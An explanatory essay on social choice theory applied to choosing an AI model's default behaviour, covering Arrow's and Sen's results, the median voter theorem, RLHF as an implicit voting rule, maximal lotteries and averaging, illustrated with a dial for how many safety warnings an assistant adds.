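# Aggregation rules for setting AI behaviour: median, average, utilitarian and welfare-based choices

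## What an aggregation rule takes in and gives out

An aggregation rule takes the preferences of many people and returns one collective choice or one collective ranking of the options. Elections and committees use such rules. Social choice theory, the field that studies them, began in eighteenth-century France with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. AI developers have recently come to need it too, because an assistant that serves a very large number of people must have some default behaviour, and those people disagree about what it should be.

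Assistants often have to decide whether to add a warning that the user didn't request. Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The assistant can give only the figure, add a line of caution, or surround the figure with advice to see a doctor. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith list excessive warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the faults that make an assistant annoying and less useful. They also suggest that Claude, when working as a general assistant, may want to mention safety and mental health if a user asks about overdoses, because the user may be vulnerable. Both considerations are reasonable, but they support opposite settings for how much warning to give.

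Letting people adjust the setting helps only partly, because someone who states no preference still gets an answer with some amount of warning in it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as an overridable "best guess" for cases where neither the user nor the developer building on the model has stated a preference. The model's developer therefore has to choose a target behaviour, the behaviour it trains or instructs the system to show by default, for people who would have chosen differently.

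### Inputs and outputs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function that assigns an output to every profile, meaning every admissible combination of individual inputs. Two procedures that always give the same output for the same profile are the same rule, even if their instructions differ. A training run can therefore apply a rule that nobody wrote down. Five people voting between two options can produce 32 profiles, and if each profile can lead to either option or a tie, there are 3³² possible rules, nearly two quadrillion. Most of these are absurd, so theorists narrow them down by setting conditions that a decent rule should meet.

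Some rules return a full ranking and some only a winner. The larger differences lie in what they take in. An ordinal preference tells us only which option a person ranks above which. A cardinal utility is a number for how good an option is for a person, so that the size of a difference means something: this person cares more about getting from A to B than from B to C. Neither kind of information is enough to tell whether one person's gain is larger than another person's. That takes an interpersonal comparison, and a good part of the theory turns on whether we can make one. Where we can, a social welfare function becomes possible, a formula that turns a list of individual utilities into one number for how good the outcome is for the group. (Arrow used the same term for something else, a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking.)

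### Five people and a dial

Suppose the assistant's readiness to add unrequested warnings is set on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means it never adds one and 10 means it adds one wherever a warning could conceivably apply. Five people must share a single setting, and their ideal points, the settings they like best, are 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10. A person with ideal point p gets utility 10 − |x − p| from setting x, so utility is 10 at the ideal point and falls by 1 for each step away from it.

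Here is how the five fare under two of the possible settings.

| Ideal point | Utility at setting 1 | Utility at setting 6 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The ordinal information is only the last column, which shows that three people prefer one setting and two prefer the other. The cardinal numbers add that the person at 3 hardly minds either way, while the person at 10 has five points at stake. Adding up the columns puts setting 6 ahead by 32 to 31. Halving both numbers for the person at 10 changes neither that person's ranking nor the relative sizes of their gaps between settings, but the totals become 30.5 for setting 1 and 29 for setting 6. The sum is meaningful only if a point is worth the same to everybody. The example ensures this by using the same formula for all five people, but a developer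 who asks five real people to rate settings out of ten has no guarantee that their points are worth the same.

### From comparisons to one reward score

Most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers, rather than collecting ratings of a dial. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer one score, to these choices. The standard fit assumes that an annotator prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and it looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards high-scoring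 answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If 60 per cent of annotators pick the painkiller answer without the warning, and only these two answers are compared, the plain answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, above the other. The gap would be the same if there were no camps and every annotator, close to indifferent, picked the plain answer six times in ten. In both cases, the fit reduces the disagreement to one number by applying an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone chose that rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function". Under idealised conditions, the rule is the one Borda proposed.

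According to Halpern and colleagues, the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Condorcet showed why this works well for some questions. If five jurors judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 68 per cent of the time, and that figure approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows. This reasoning applies to whether the assistant gave the correct dose, but probably not, or not fully, to how much cautioning an adult should have to read. If there is no correct answer, hiring more annotators only measures their disagreement more precisely.

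### Arrow's theorem

Letting people vote can fail to settle the choice, because majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter is consistent. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. For example, three voters might be choosing between no warning, a short one and a full one. The first ranks them none, short, full. The second ranks them short, full, none. The third thinks a warning is worth having only if it is thorough, and ranks them full, none, short. Two of the three then prefer none to short, two prefer short to full, and two prefer full to none.

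Arrow asked whether some cleverer way of combining rankings would avoid such trouble. He put five conditions on it:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the collective ranking is complete and has no cycles, so that if the group puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
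- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on where they place C.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

With at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except ordering. The Borda rule gives an ordering but breaks independence.

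*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that anyone who works from rankings, and wants neither dictators nor people with vetoes, must relax independence. For the warnings dial, this means that the choice between two settings may depend on which other settings were listed. That is uncomfortable but not obviously unreasonable, because where people rank the other settings may hint at how strongly they feel about these two.

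### Sen's reply

Arrow's framework accepts only rankings. Like most economists by the 1940s, he held that interpersonal comparisons of utility have no meaning. Amartya Sen traced the impossibility result to the exclusion of these comparisons. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999), his Nobel lecture, explains that the impossibility remains even if everyone has a cardinal (numerical) utility scale, as long as the scales can't be compared between people. Allowing even quite weak comparisons removes it.

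The rules we can use depend on what kind of comparison we can make between people. If we can say who is worse off than whom, but not by how much, we can use maximin, which chooses the option whose worst-off person is best off. If we can compare gains and losses but not levels, we can use the utilitarian rule, which chooses the option with the largest sum of utilities. A well-known theorem by John Harsanyi also supports this rule. If we have only a common zero line, we can still use a crude rule that counts how many people fall below it. Each of these rules satisfies the counterparts of Arrow's five conditions. With still richer information, we can use formulas between the sum and maximin, such as Gini weights, which give people more weight the worse off they are.

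Sen thinks that rough comparisons between people's gains and losses are often enough. His example is the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome we can safely put below the combined loss of all the other Romans, without measuring either exactly. The dial is a harder case, since no one suffers very much and the totals for settings 1 and 6 are only one point apart, but a lopsided conflict over a default could well be clear enough to judge this way.

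It is less clear what we should compare. Sen warns that people who have long gone without may train themselves to want little, so their reported satisfaction hides their deprivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the opposite worry about people with expensive tastes, which is whether someone content with cheap food should count as no worse off than someone whom only caviar satisfies. Sen's reply avoids the impossibility, but Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both levels and differences of utility are comparable, the feasible rules must still ignore a range of distributional issues.

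### Why some rules are still better than others

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule that uses only rankings can meet all five of Arrow's conditions on every conceivable profile. The theorem doesn't measure how badly or how often a given rule fails, so it doesn't imply that all rules are equally good. A rule that always returns the same fixed ranking, whatever anyone prefers, breaks only one of the conditions, weak Pareto. The Borda rule also breaks only one. Nobody would call them equally good ways to set a default, so counting broken conditions can't be the right way to grade rules.

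Not every profile comes up in practice, either. The majority cycle among the three voters above depended on a voter who preferred both extremes to the middle. Each of the five people on the dial likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal point in either direction, and majority cycles cannot occur when everyone's preferences have this shape.

Sen argues more generally that impossibility theorems are no cause for despair. To single out one rule by argument, we add conditions until only one rule meets them all, and one more condition would eliminate that rule too. A good argument for a particular rule is therefore always close to an impossibility result. We should ask whether the conditions are reasonable for the decision at hand.

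### What a rule can claim to represent

The right choice depends on what the developer wants to be able to say about the result. Setting 1 beats setting 6 by three votes to two, and a default can reasonably represent the majority. But the vote doesn't measure how the result affects the two people who lose, and setting 1 is bad for them.

A developer might instead want to report a typical or central opinion, as a pollster would. The developer would then look for the setting that best sums up the five ideal points, rather than choose between two settings. That setting may be one that none of the five people would have picked. With three people bunched at the low end and two near the top, there may also be no typical person in the group.

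The developer may instead claim that the default serves people well as a group, which may mean that their total welfare is high or that it is shared fairly. Setting 6 lost the vote, but its total is slightly higher than setting 1's, at 32 points against 31. The gap is larger for the worst-off person, who gets 5 points under setting 6 and 1 under setting 1.

When everybody has the same amount at stake between two options, the majority's choice also has the larger total. For unequal stakes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that weighting each vote in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose maximises the total. Here, the three people who prefer setting 1 have 5, 3 and 1 points at stake and the two who prefer setting 6 have 5 each, so setting 6 wins the weighted vote 10 to 9.

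These claims need different inputs, and it is easy to collect the wrong ones. Rankings are a natural input for a vote, because voters can hardly put more than that on a ballot. They are a poor basis for judging welfare, and Sen gives two reasons: the count leaves out people who do not take part, and the ballots do not compare one person's well-being with another's. Both reasons apply to annotation data. The annotators are seldom the people who will live with the default, and their pairwise choices do not measure how much any of them cares. A developer who calls the outcome of such training "what is best for users" is using voting data to support a claim about welfare.

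### The programme of 2024

Voting theorists and alignment researchers had worked mostly apart until a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 brought some of them together. In a position paper that came out of the workshop, Conitzer and colleagues turned scattered observations into an explicit research programme. They argue that developers already aggregate preferences, in an opaque way, and should do it deliberately. They ask what the options are, who should give feedback and in what form, how to combine it, and whether one system should serve everybody. Developers who write the target behaviour down as a list of principles still face these questions, because somebody has to decide who has a say in the list.

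They also show how much hangs on the rule. Suppose that 23 people rank three answers as follows.

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three respectable rules pick three different winners from the same people with the same opinions. The Borda rule puts C first, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff drops C because it has the fewest first-place votes, passes those votes on, and elects A by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares every two options head to head, resolves the resulting cycle here by discarding the narrowest majority, and elects B.

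The paper mainly proposes putting an explicit rule inside the training process. In one version, several people rank the same answers, the developer merges their rankings using a rule it has openly chosen, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how people with given characteristics would rate an answer, simulates a representative population, and combines the predicted ratings with a formula. The first version needs only ordinal information. The second uses ratings as numbers, and if the formula is a sum, it requires the comparisons between people that Arrow thought meaningless.

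Classical voting theory does not apply unchanged, however, because an election has a short list of candidates, whereas an assistant can produce endless different answers, of which annotators see only a few. Halpern and colleagues add that people interact with the trained assistant, not the reward model, so a reward model that combines preferences well can still produce an assistant that does not combine them well. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, write that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people's preferences, and that it remains unclear what should replace it.

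## Majority rule and the median voter

Pairwise majority voting compares options two at a time and ranks one above the other if more people prefer it. An option that beats every other option in these votes is the Condorcet winner. The rule needs only ordinal preferences, and anyone who has people's full rankings can work out the results without holding a separate vote on each pair.

The warnings dial has a Condorcet winner, setting 3. The people at 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to any higher setting, and the people at 3, 8 and 10 prefer it to any lower one, because each of those changes would move the dial away from them. Setting 3 therefore gets at least three of the five votes against any alternative. It beats setting 6 by three to two and setting 0 by four to one, since the person at 2 also prefers 3 to 0.

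### The median voter theorem

The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. It applies when preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has one ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The decline need not be equally steep on both sides. Suppose the number of people, n, is odd, and let m be the median ideal point, the middle one when we list them in order.

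1. Take any option y to the right of m.
2. For everyone whose ideal point is at m or to its left, m lies closer to the ideal point than y does, and on the same side. All of these people prefer m to y.
3. There are at least (n + 1)/2 of them, which is a majority, so m beats y.
4. The same argument in mirror image covers any y to the left of m. So m beats every other option.

The proof doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains that if people also prefer whichever of two options is nearer to their ideal point, as they do on the dial, the majority ranks the options exactly as the median person does. Setting 1 beat setting 6 in the earlier vote because 1 is two steps from the median person's ideal point of 3, and 6 is three steps from it. We can therefore predict any vote between two settings if we know which one the person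 at 3 prefers.

With an even number of people, there may be no outright winner. If the person at 10 dropped out, every setting from 2 to 3 would at least tie with any other setting, but none would beat all the others.

Black's theorem requires people to agree on how the options are ordered along a line, but not on which option is best. Such agreement is plausible for warnings if they differ only in how cautious they are. The condition fails for someone like the third voter in the earlier cycle, who would rather have no warning than a short one. Some theorists think discussion helps by leading people to see a question along one shared dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that evidence from deliberative opinion polls, which ask people for their preferences before and after a discussion, is consistent with this idea but not yet conclusive.

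### Why exaggerating does not help

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may have any preferences and at least three outcomes are possible, every rule that always returns a single winner either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a person for misreporting their preferences. Some rules avoid both problems when preferences are single-peaked.

Suppose the developer asks the five people for their ideal points and sets the dial to the median. The person at 8 wants more warnings than setting 3 gives, so they report 10. The reports are now 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, and the median is still 3. Any other report above 3 would have the same result. A report below 3 would move the median further from 8. If they reported 0, for example, it would fall to 2. Likewise, the person at 1 gains nothing by reporting 0, and would push the dial up to 8 by reporting 9. People can move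 the median only by reporting a position on the far side of it, and that moves it further from what they want. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, asked which other rules are strategyproof. He considered rules that use only people's ideal points, treat everyone alike, and never pick an option when everyone would prefer another. The strategyproof rules of this kind all take the median of the real ballots and some added fixed ballots. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, gives the exact form, in which there is one fewer fixed ballot than there are people.

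For the dial, that means four fixed ballots. If two are at 0 and two at 10, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median, 3. If all four are at 5, the nine ballots are 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 8 and 10, and the median is 5. The dial then stays at 5 unless all five people are on the same side of it. If all four are at 10, the dial goes to the highest ideal point, 10. A developer can therefore make a rule impossible to game and still tilt it heavily towards a setting chosen in advance, so someone has to justify where the fixed ballots go.

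Fixed ballots are useful in practice when the number of people is even. Suppose two people have ideal points 4 and 6, and the developer sets the dial to the midpoint, 5. The person at 4 can report 2 and bring the midpoint down to 4. Adding one fixed ballot and taking the median of the three removes this incentive to misreport.

### Strength of feeling

A rule that uses only ideal points can't respond to how much people care. Suppose the person at 10 cares five times as much as the others, and so loses five points for each step away from 10. If the dial moved from 3 to 10, this person would gain 35 points and the other four would lose 18 in total, but the median stays at 3.

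Most changes in people's positions also leave the median unchanged. If the people at 8 and 10 both moved to 4, the median would still be 3. But if the person at 3 moved to 8, the ideal points would be 1, 2, 8, 8 and 10, and the median would jump to 8. When a group splits into two camps of nearly equal size, the median lies in one camp or the other, and a few people can decide which. If a developer surveys a sample of such a group, the default could land at either end depending on who happens to be sampled.

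### More than one dial

The theorem doesn't extend to behaviour with many dimensions, such as an assistant's. Suppose an assistant has separate warning dials for medical, legal and financial questions, each from 0 to 10. Ana wants full warnings on medical questions and none elsewhere, so her ideal point is (10, 0, 0). Ben wants them only on legal questions, (0, 10, 0), and Chloe only on financial ones, (0, 0, 10). Between any two combinations of settings, each person prefers the one with the shorter straight-line distance to their ideal point.

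Taking the median dial by dial gives (0, 0, 0), because on each topic two of the three people want no warnings. That bundle is 10 away from each person's ideal, while (3, 3, 3) is only √(7² + 3² + 3²), or about 8.2, away. All three would therefore rather have some warnings on every topic than the median result of none.

Voting on whole bundles doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the group starts at (3, 3, 3) and somebody puts the following proposals to a vote one after another. The numbers are distances from each person's ideal point, so lower is better.

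| Bundle (medical, legal, financial) | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Who votes for it over the bundle above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3) | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | (start) |
| (5, 5, 0) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 12.2 | Ana and Ben |
| (0, 8, 2) | 13.0 | 2.8 | 11.3 | Ben and Chloe |
| (0, 0, 0) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Ana and Chloe |

Each proposal wins two to one, but after three votes the group has a bundle that all three members like less than the one they started with. They would then vote unanimously to return to (3, 3, 3), and the sequence could begin again.

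With two or more dimensions, there is usually no Condorcet winner. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that one exists, roughly speaking, only if one person's ideal point is at the centre and everyone else pairs off on exactly opposite sides of it. Adding people doesn't remove the need for balance. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended the condition to a continuous spread of voters, where the number who want to move in any set of directions must still equal the number who want to move in the opposite ones. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that without a Condorcet winner, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any point to almost any other. Whoever sets the agenda can then steer the group nearly anywhere, including to outcomes that everyone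 dislikes.

Miller thinks that talk of chaos is exaggerated, and he has a point. To steer voters to a remote outcome, the agenda-setter has to know everyone's preferences, and everyone has to vote without looking ahead. If the ideal points are close to balanced, the path there takes many votes and jumps wildly back and forth, which people would presumably notice. Outcomes in experiments and in theoretical models of elections and committees tend to be fairly near the centre.

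Institutions can also create stability by restricting what people may propose. If the group may change only one dial at a time, (0, 0, 0) is stable, since raising any one dial pleases only one person. But that stability depends on how the developer defined the dials. Ana, Ben and Chloe each want ten points of warning in total and disagree only about where to put them. If one dial had set the total and two others had divided it, the median total would have been 10, not 0.

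This matters for training because developers often collect feedback on several criteria, such as how helpful and how harmless an answer is. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, notes that deciding each issue separately can be strategyproof when people's views on one issue don't depend on the others, but can still leave everyone worse off than necessary. It adds that views on helpfulness and harmlessness often depend on each other, since a very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm.

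How far apart two bundles seem also depends on how people weigh their misses. Straight-line distance makes one big miss worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. If Ana, Ben and Chloe instead added up their misses on the three dials, each would have a total of 10 points at (0, 0, 0) and 13 at (3, 3, 3), so none of them would want to move from the first bundle to the second.

Walsh (2020), in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space*, reports a result by Hans Peters and colleagues for preferences based on straight-line distance. With two dimensions and an odd number of people, taking the median on each dimension is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and never picks a point that is worse for everyone than another. No rule has all three properties in three or more dimensions.

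One substitute is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's ideal point. On a single scale, it is the same as the ordinary median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the point where the outcome settles if each voter pulls it towards their own ideal point with the same force. A colluding minority can't move it wherever they like, but a single person can still gain by lying. Walsh gives the example of four people at (0, 0), (0, 2), (12, 0) and (12, 2), whose geometric median is (6, 1). If the person at (12, 0) claims to be at (12, 2), the outcome moves to (12, 2), which is 2 units from their true ideal point instead of about 6.

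El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in the worst case there is no limit to the factor by which a voter can bring the outcome closer to their preferred position by lying, but that with high probability there is a limit when there are many voters and their positions follow a smooth distribution. They also see a risk of a vicious circle, because strategic voters do best by reporting positions closer to the dimension that already divides the others most. If everybody did so, the vote would in effect be about that dimension alone.

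Requiring more than a bare majority can also restore stability. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) shows that if preferences vary across the population in certain ways, no proposal can win 64 per cent of the vote against the mean voter's favourite point. Ana, Ben and Chloe are too far apart to meet those conditions, and two of the three, or 67 per cent, prefer (5, 5, 0) to the average of their ideal points.

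### Cycles and lotteries

Cycles can also arise without dials, when the developer chooses from a short list of options that don't form a line. There is one in Conitzer and colleagues' example, which applies three different rules to 23 people's rankings of three answers. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Whichever answer the developer picks, a majority would prefer one of the others.

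How often cycles occur depends on how varied people's rankings are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cycles become likely in large groups if every possible combination of rankings is equally probable. Even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Real opinions are seldom that random, so cycles are probably uncommon when people rank only two or three answers. The result about several dimensions is harder to dismiss because an assistant's answers can vary in many ways.

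One response is to choose by lottery instead of looking for a single winner. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that, on average, no other option or lottery has a majority over it. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it. We can find the lottery by imagining a game in which two players each pick an option, and the winner scores the margin by which people prefer the winning option to the other. A player who picks according to the maximal lottery is sure of not losing on average. We know from game theory that such a lottery always exists.

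For the 23 people, let the probabilities be p(A), p(B) and p(C). Against an opponent who always plays A, the mix gains seven votes when it produces C and loses one when it produces B, so it breaks even when p(B) = 7p(C). Against an opponent who always plays B, it gains one with A and loses three with C, so it breaks even when p(A) = 3p(C). The probabilities add up to 1, so they are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. The mix also breaks even against C, since 3 × 7/11 = 7 × 3/11. B gets the largest share because only A beats it, by a single vote, and A loses to C by seven. The Borda rule's winner, C, gets the smallest share.

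In the evenly balanced cycle between no warning, a short one and a full one, the lottery would give each option a one-third chance. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it, so on the dial it would choose setting 3 every time.

Lotteries suit language models better than they suit parliaments, because the models already choose their words partly at random. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that randomness can also be fairer on controversial questions, where any one answer leaves out something important to one side. That argument is weaker for questions about a dangerous dose, because two people could ask the same question and get different amounts of warning by chance, which would be hard to explain to the one who got less.

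### Training a model towards the lottery

An ordinary reward model can't represent a cycle in preferences, because it gives each answer a single score, which always puts the answers in order. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by using the pairwise comparisons directly instead of converting them to scores. Halpern and colleagues describe the method.

The developer starts with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the share of people who prefer one to the other. It then trains the assistant to give answers that people would prefer to an opponent's. If the opponent never changed, the assistant would learn whichever answer beat it. For the 23 people, the assistant would learn to answer A against an opponent that always answered B. The developer therefore uses versions of the assistant itself as the opponent, so that the opponent changes too. Once the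 assistant mostly answers A, C becomes the winning answer, and then B. Training aims for the mix of answers at which switching no longer helps. In symbols, it looks for the policy π (the assistant's way of choosing answers) that maximises the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π ≻ π′), the probability that people prefer π's answer to π′'s.

With a fixed prompt, a finite list of answers and no other constraints, this policy is exactly the maximal lottery. In practice, developers keep the drift penalty used in RLHF, so the trained assistant ends up somewhere between its original behaviour and the lottery. Maximal lotteries have a good worst-case guarantee for total welfare among rules that use only anonymous comparisons. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the result, but adding near-copies can, even when the differences are tiny.

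None of this gives minorities a share of the answers proportional to their numbers. If 51 per cent of people prefer the plain answer to every alternative, the unconstrained target is the plain answer every time, just as it would be if 99 per cent preferred it. The lottery mixes answers only when majorities conflict.

### Whom the majority's choice represents

The median setting is one person's ideal, and that person decides every vote between two settings of the dial, but the rest of the majority changes with the proposal. The people at 1, 2 and 3 defeat any higher setting, and those at 3, 8 and 10 defeat any lower one. The two people who want many warnings therefore have some influence, because without them the other three would settle on 2. If the only two options are settings 1 and 6, for example, they lose.

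The best-known argument for majority rule in this two-option case is Kenneth May's 1952 proof that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must handle every combination of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond positively to votes, so that a tie breaks in favour of an option that gains a vote. A developer who uses majority rule doesn't have to decide whose feelings are stronger, or whether Ana's points are worth the same as Ben's. This is an advantage when the developer has a stake in the result, because judgements about strength of feeling are easy to skew. Some developers already use majority rule, without describing it as a vote, when they replace annotators' split judgements with the majority's label before training.

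Self-interest is another reason to support majority rule. If you think you're equally likely to be on either side of a question, and you care equally about winning in both cases, majority rule gives you the best expected result, by the Rae–Taylor theorem. Majority rule also leaves the fewest people on the losing side.

The usual objection is the tyranny of the majority: a larger group can override a smaller one repeatedly, however much this harms the smaller group. The Rae–Taylor argument doesn't resolve this, because members of a lasting minority are not equally likely to be on either side of a vote. Suppose the people at 8 and 10 want more caution because they are ill or look after someone who is. They will probably want more caution on related questions too, and they'll be outvoted on those as well. A developer who settles hundreds of defaults by majority vote could give one group of users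 what it wants nearly every time and another almost never, even though every vote counts equally.

Requiring a larger majority for any change protects minorities, but also the existing setting. If four of the five people had to agree before the dial could move, they could never replace a setting from 2 to 8. A developer who started at 7 would stay at 7, though three of the five would much prefer a lower setting. Such a rule violates May's condition that both options be treated alike, and it is fair only if there is a good reason to favour the existing default.

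Another form of protection is to keep some matters out of the vote. Sen argued that each person should have the final say over some personal matters, such as which side to sleep on. Majority voting does not guarantee this, and adding such a guarantee is difficult. Sen proved that giving just two people the final say over one pair of options each can conflict with the principle that a unanimous preference should prevail. The conflict arises from preferences about what other people do, such as wanting a neighbour not to read a certain book.

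People have preferences about what AI systems show to others, and some are reasonable. Stanford gives the example of not wanting others to see instructions for building a bomb. The number of warnings an adult sees about their own painkillers seems much more like a private matter. For settings like this, a developer can let each user choose for their own conversations and use the median only for users who haven't stated a preference.

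## Averaging people's stated positions

The median uses only the order of people's positions, so it can leave a large minority far from what it wants. The obvious alternative is the mean, which on the warnings dial is (1 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 10)/5, or 4.8. None of the five people asked for 4.8, and it would lose a vote against the median, 3, by three to two. But it is much better for the two people who want many warnings, because the person at 10 is 5.2 steps from it instead of 7, and the person at 8 is 3.2 instead of 5.

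The mean responds gradually to every change in people's positions. If the person at 3 moved to 8, the median would jump by five steps, but the mean would rise only from 4.8 to 5.8. The mean therefore depends less than the median on who happens to be sampled.

The mean is only meaningful if the distances between the numbers are. Suppose the length of the warnings grows with the square of the setting, so that the five people want 1, 4, 9, 64 and 100 words. The average is 35.6 words, which corresponds to a setting of about 6. The median is 9 words, which is setting 3 again. A developer who takes the mean has to decide whether to average settings, words or something else, and the decision changes the result.

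### What the mean and the median minimise

The mean is the setting with the smallest sum of squared distances to people's ideal points. If m is the mean of n ideal points p, then for any setting x

Σ(x − p)² = Σ(m − p)² + n(x − m)².

The last term is zero only when x equals m. On the dial, the sum of squares is 62.8 at the mean and 79 at setting 3.

The median minimises the sum of the plain distances. If we turn the dial up slightly, the setting moves closer to each person above it by the same amount as it moves away from each person below it. This reduces the total distance as long as more people are above the setting than below, so the total stops falling at the median. The total distance is 15 steps at setting 3 and 16.8 at the mean.

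The choice between the median and the mean depends on how fast harm grows with distance. If each extra step from your ideal point adds the same harm, the median does the least total harm. If harm grows with the square of the distance, a miss of six steps is four times as bad as a miss of three, and the mean does the least harm. Moving the dial from 3 to 4 then adds one unit of harm for the person at 3 but removes thirteen (49 − 36) for the person at 10. If harm grows with the cube of the distance, the best setting would be about 5.1, and with higher powers it approaches 5.5, halfway between the two most extreme people.

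For warnings, it seems plausible that harm grows faster than distance. One extra sentence does little harm, but an assistant that constantly lectures people, or never mentions a danger, fails them more seriously. That is a reason to go higher than the median, but it doesn't establish that squared distance is the right measure.

### Who gains by exaggerating

Suppose the person at 8 reports 10. The mean rises from 4.8 to 5.2, closer to what they want, while the median stays at 3. If the scale had no upper limit, they could report 24 and bring the mean to exactly 8.

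The others can do the same. Everyone then reports 0 if they want fewer warnings than the result and 10 if they want more. With three zeros and two tens, the mean is 4, and nobody can gain by changing their report. One of Moulin's strategyproof rules gives the same result by taking the median of people's true ideal points and four fixed ballots at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is still moderate when everybody exaggerates, but the developer learns almost nothing about what people want. If only some people exaggerate, they gain at the expense of those who were honest.

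### Dividing a fixed amount

Averaging makes most sense when people are deciding how to divide something into shares. For example, they might divide a six-line answer about painkillers between the dose, a warning and advice on where to get help. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for problems like this, such as splitting a town's budget or a conference timetable. Each person proposes a division, and their dissatisfaction is the sum of the gaps between the amounts they proposed and the amounts chosen.

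The average meets eight of the ten conditions in the study, more than any other rule. These are the most important of them:

- Score-unanimity: if everyone gives an item the same share, it gets that share.
- Score-representation: if k of the n people give an item at least a share γ, it gets at least γ × k/n.
- Independence: an item's share depends only on what people proposed for that item.
- Participation: nobody does better by staying away.

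Of the eight rules, only the average guarantees score-representation. If three of five people want the whole answer to be about the dose and two want it all to be about getting help, the average gives 60% of the lines to the dose and 40% to getting help. The counterpart of the median, which minimises total dissatisfaction, gives every line to the dose.

The average fails the other two conditions. It isn't strategyproof, because people who want an item to get more than the average gives it can raise the average by overstating what they want. It also isn't Pareto-optimal, meaning it sometimes picks a division when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The following example, adapted from the study, has six lines to divide.

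| | Dose | Warning | Getting help | Distance from the average | Distance from (0, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's proposal | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben's proposal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Chloe's proposal | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |

Switching from the average to Ana's proposal helps Ana and costs Ben and Chloe nothing.

Elkind and colleagues cite a proof that no rule for this setting is strategyproof, Pareto-optimal and proportional, even if proportionality only has to hold when each person wants everything to go to a single item. The independent markets rule is strategyproof and proportional in this sense, but it can override agreement. If two people both give an item 80 per cent and disagree only about the rest, the rule may give that item 60 per cent. Elkind and colleagues also prove that with three or more items, the average is the only rule that treats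 people alike and meets both score-unanimity and independence, so meeting these conditions means accepting a rule that people can manipulate by exaggerating.

They suggest that this matters less in large groups, where people can't easily predict what others will propose. This offers a developer little reassurance, because people can exaggerate without knowing much about others' proposals. The person at 8 on the dial only needs to guess that the result will be below 8.

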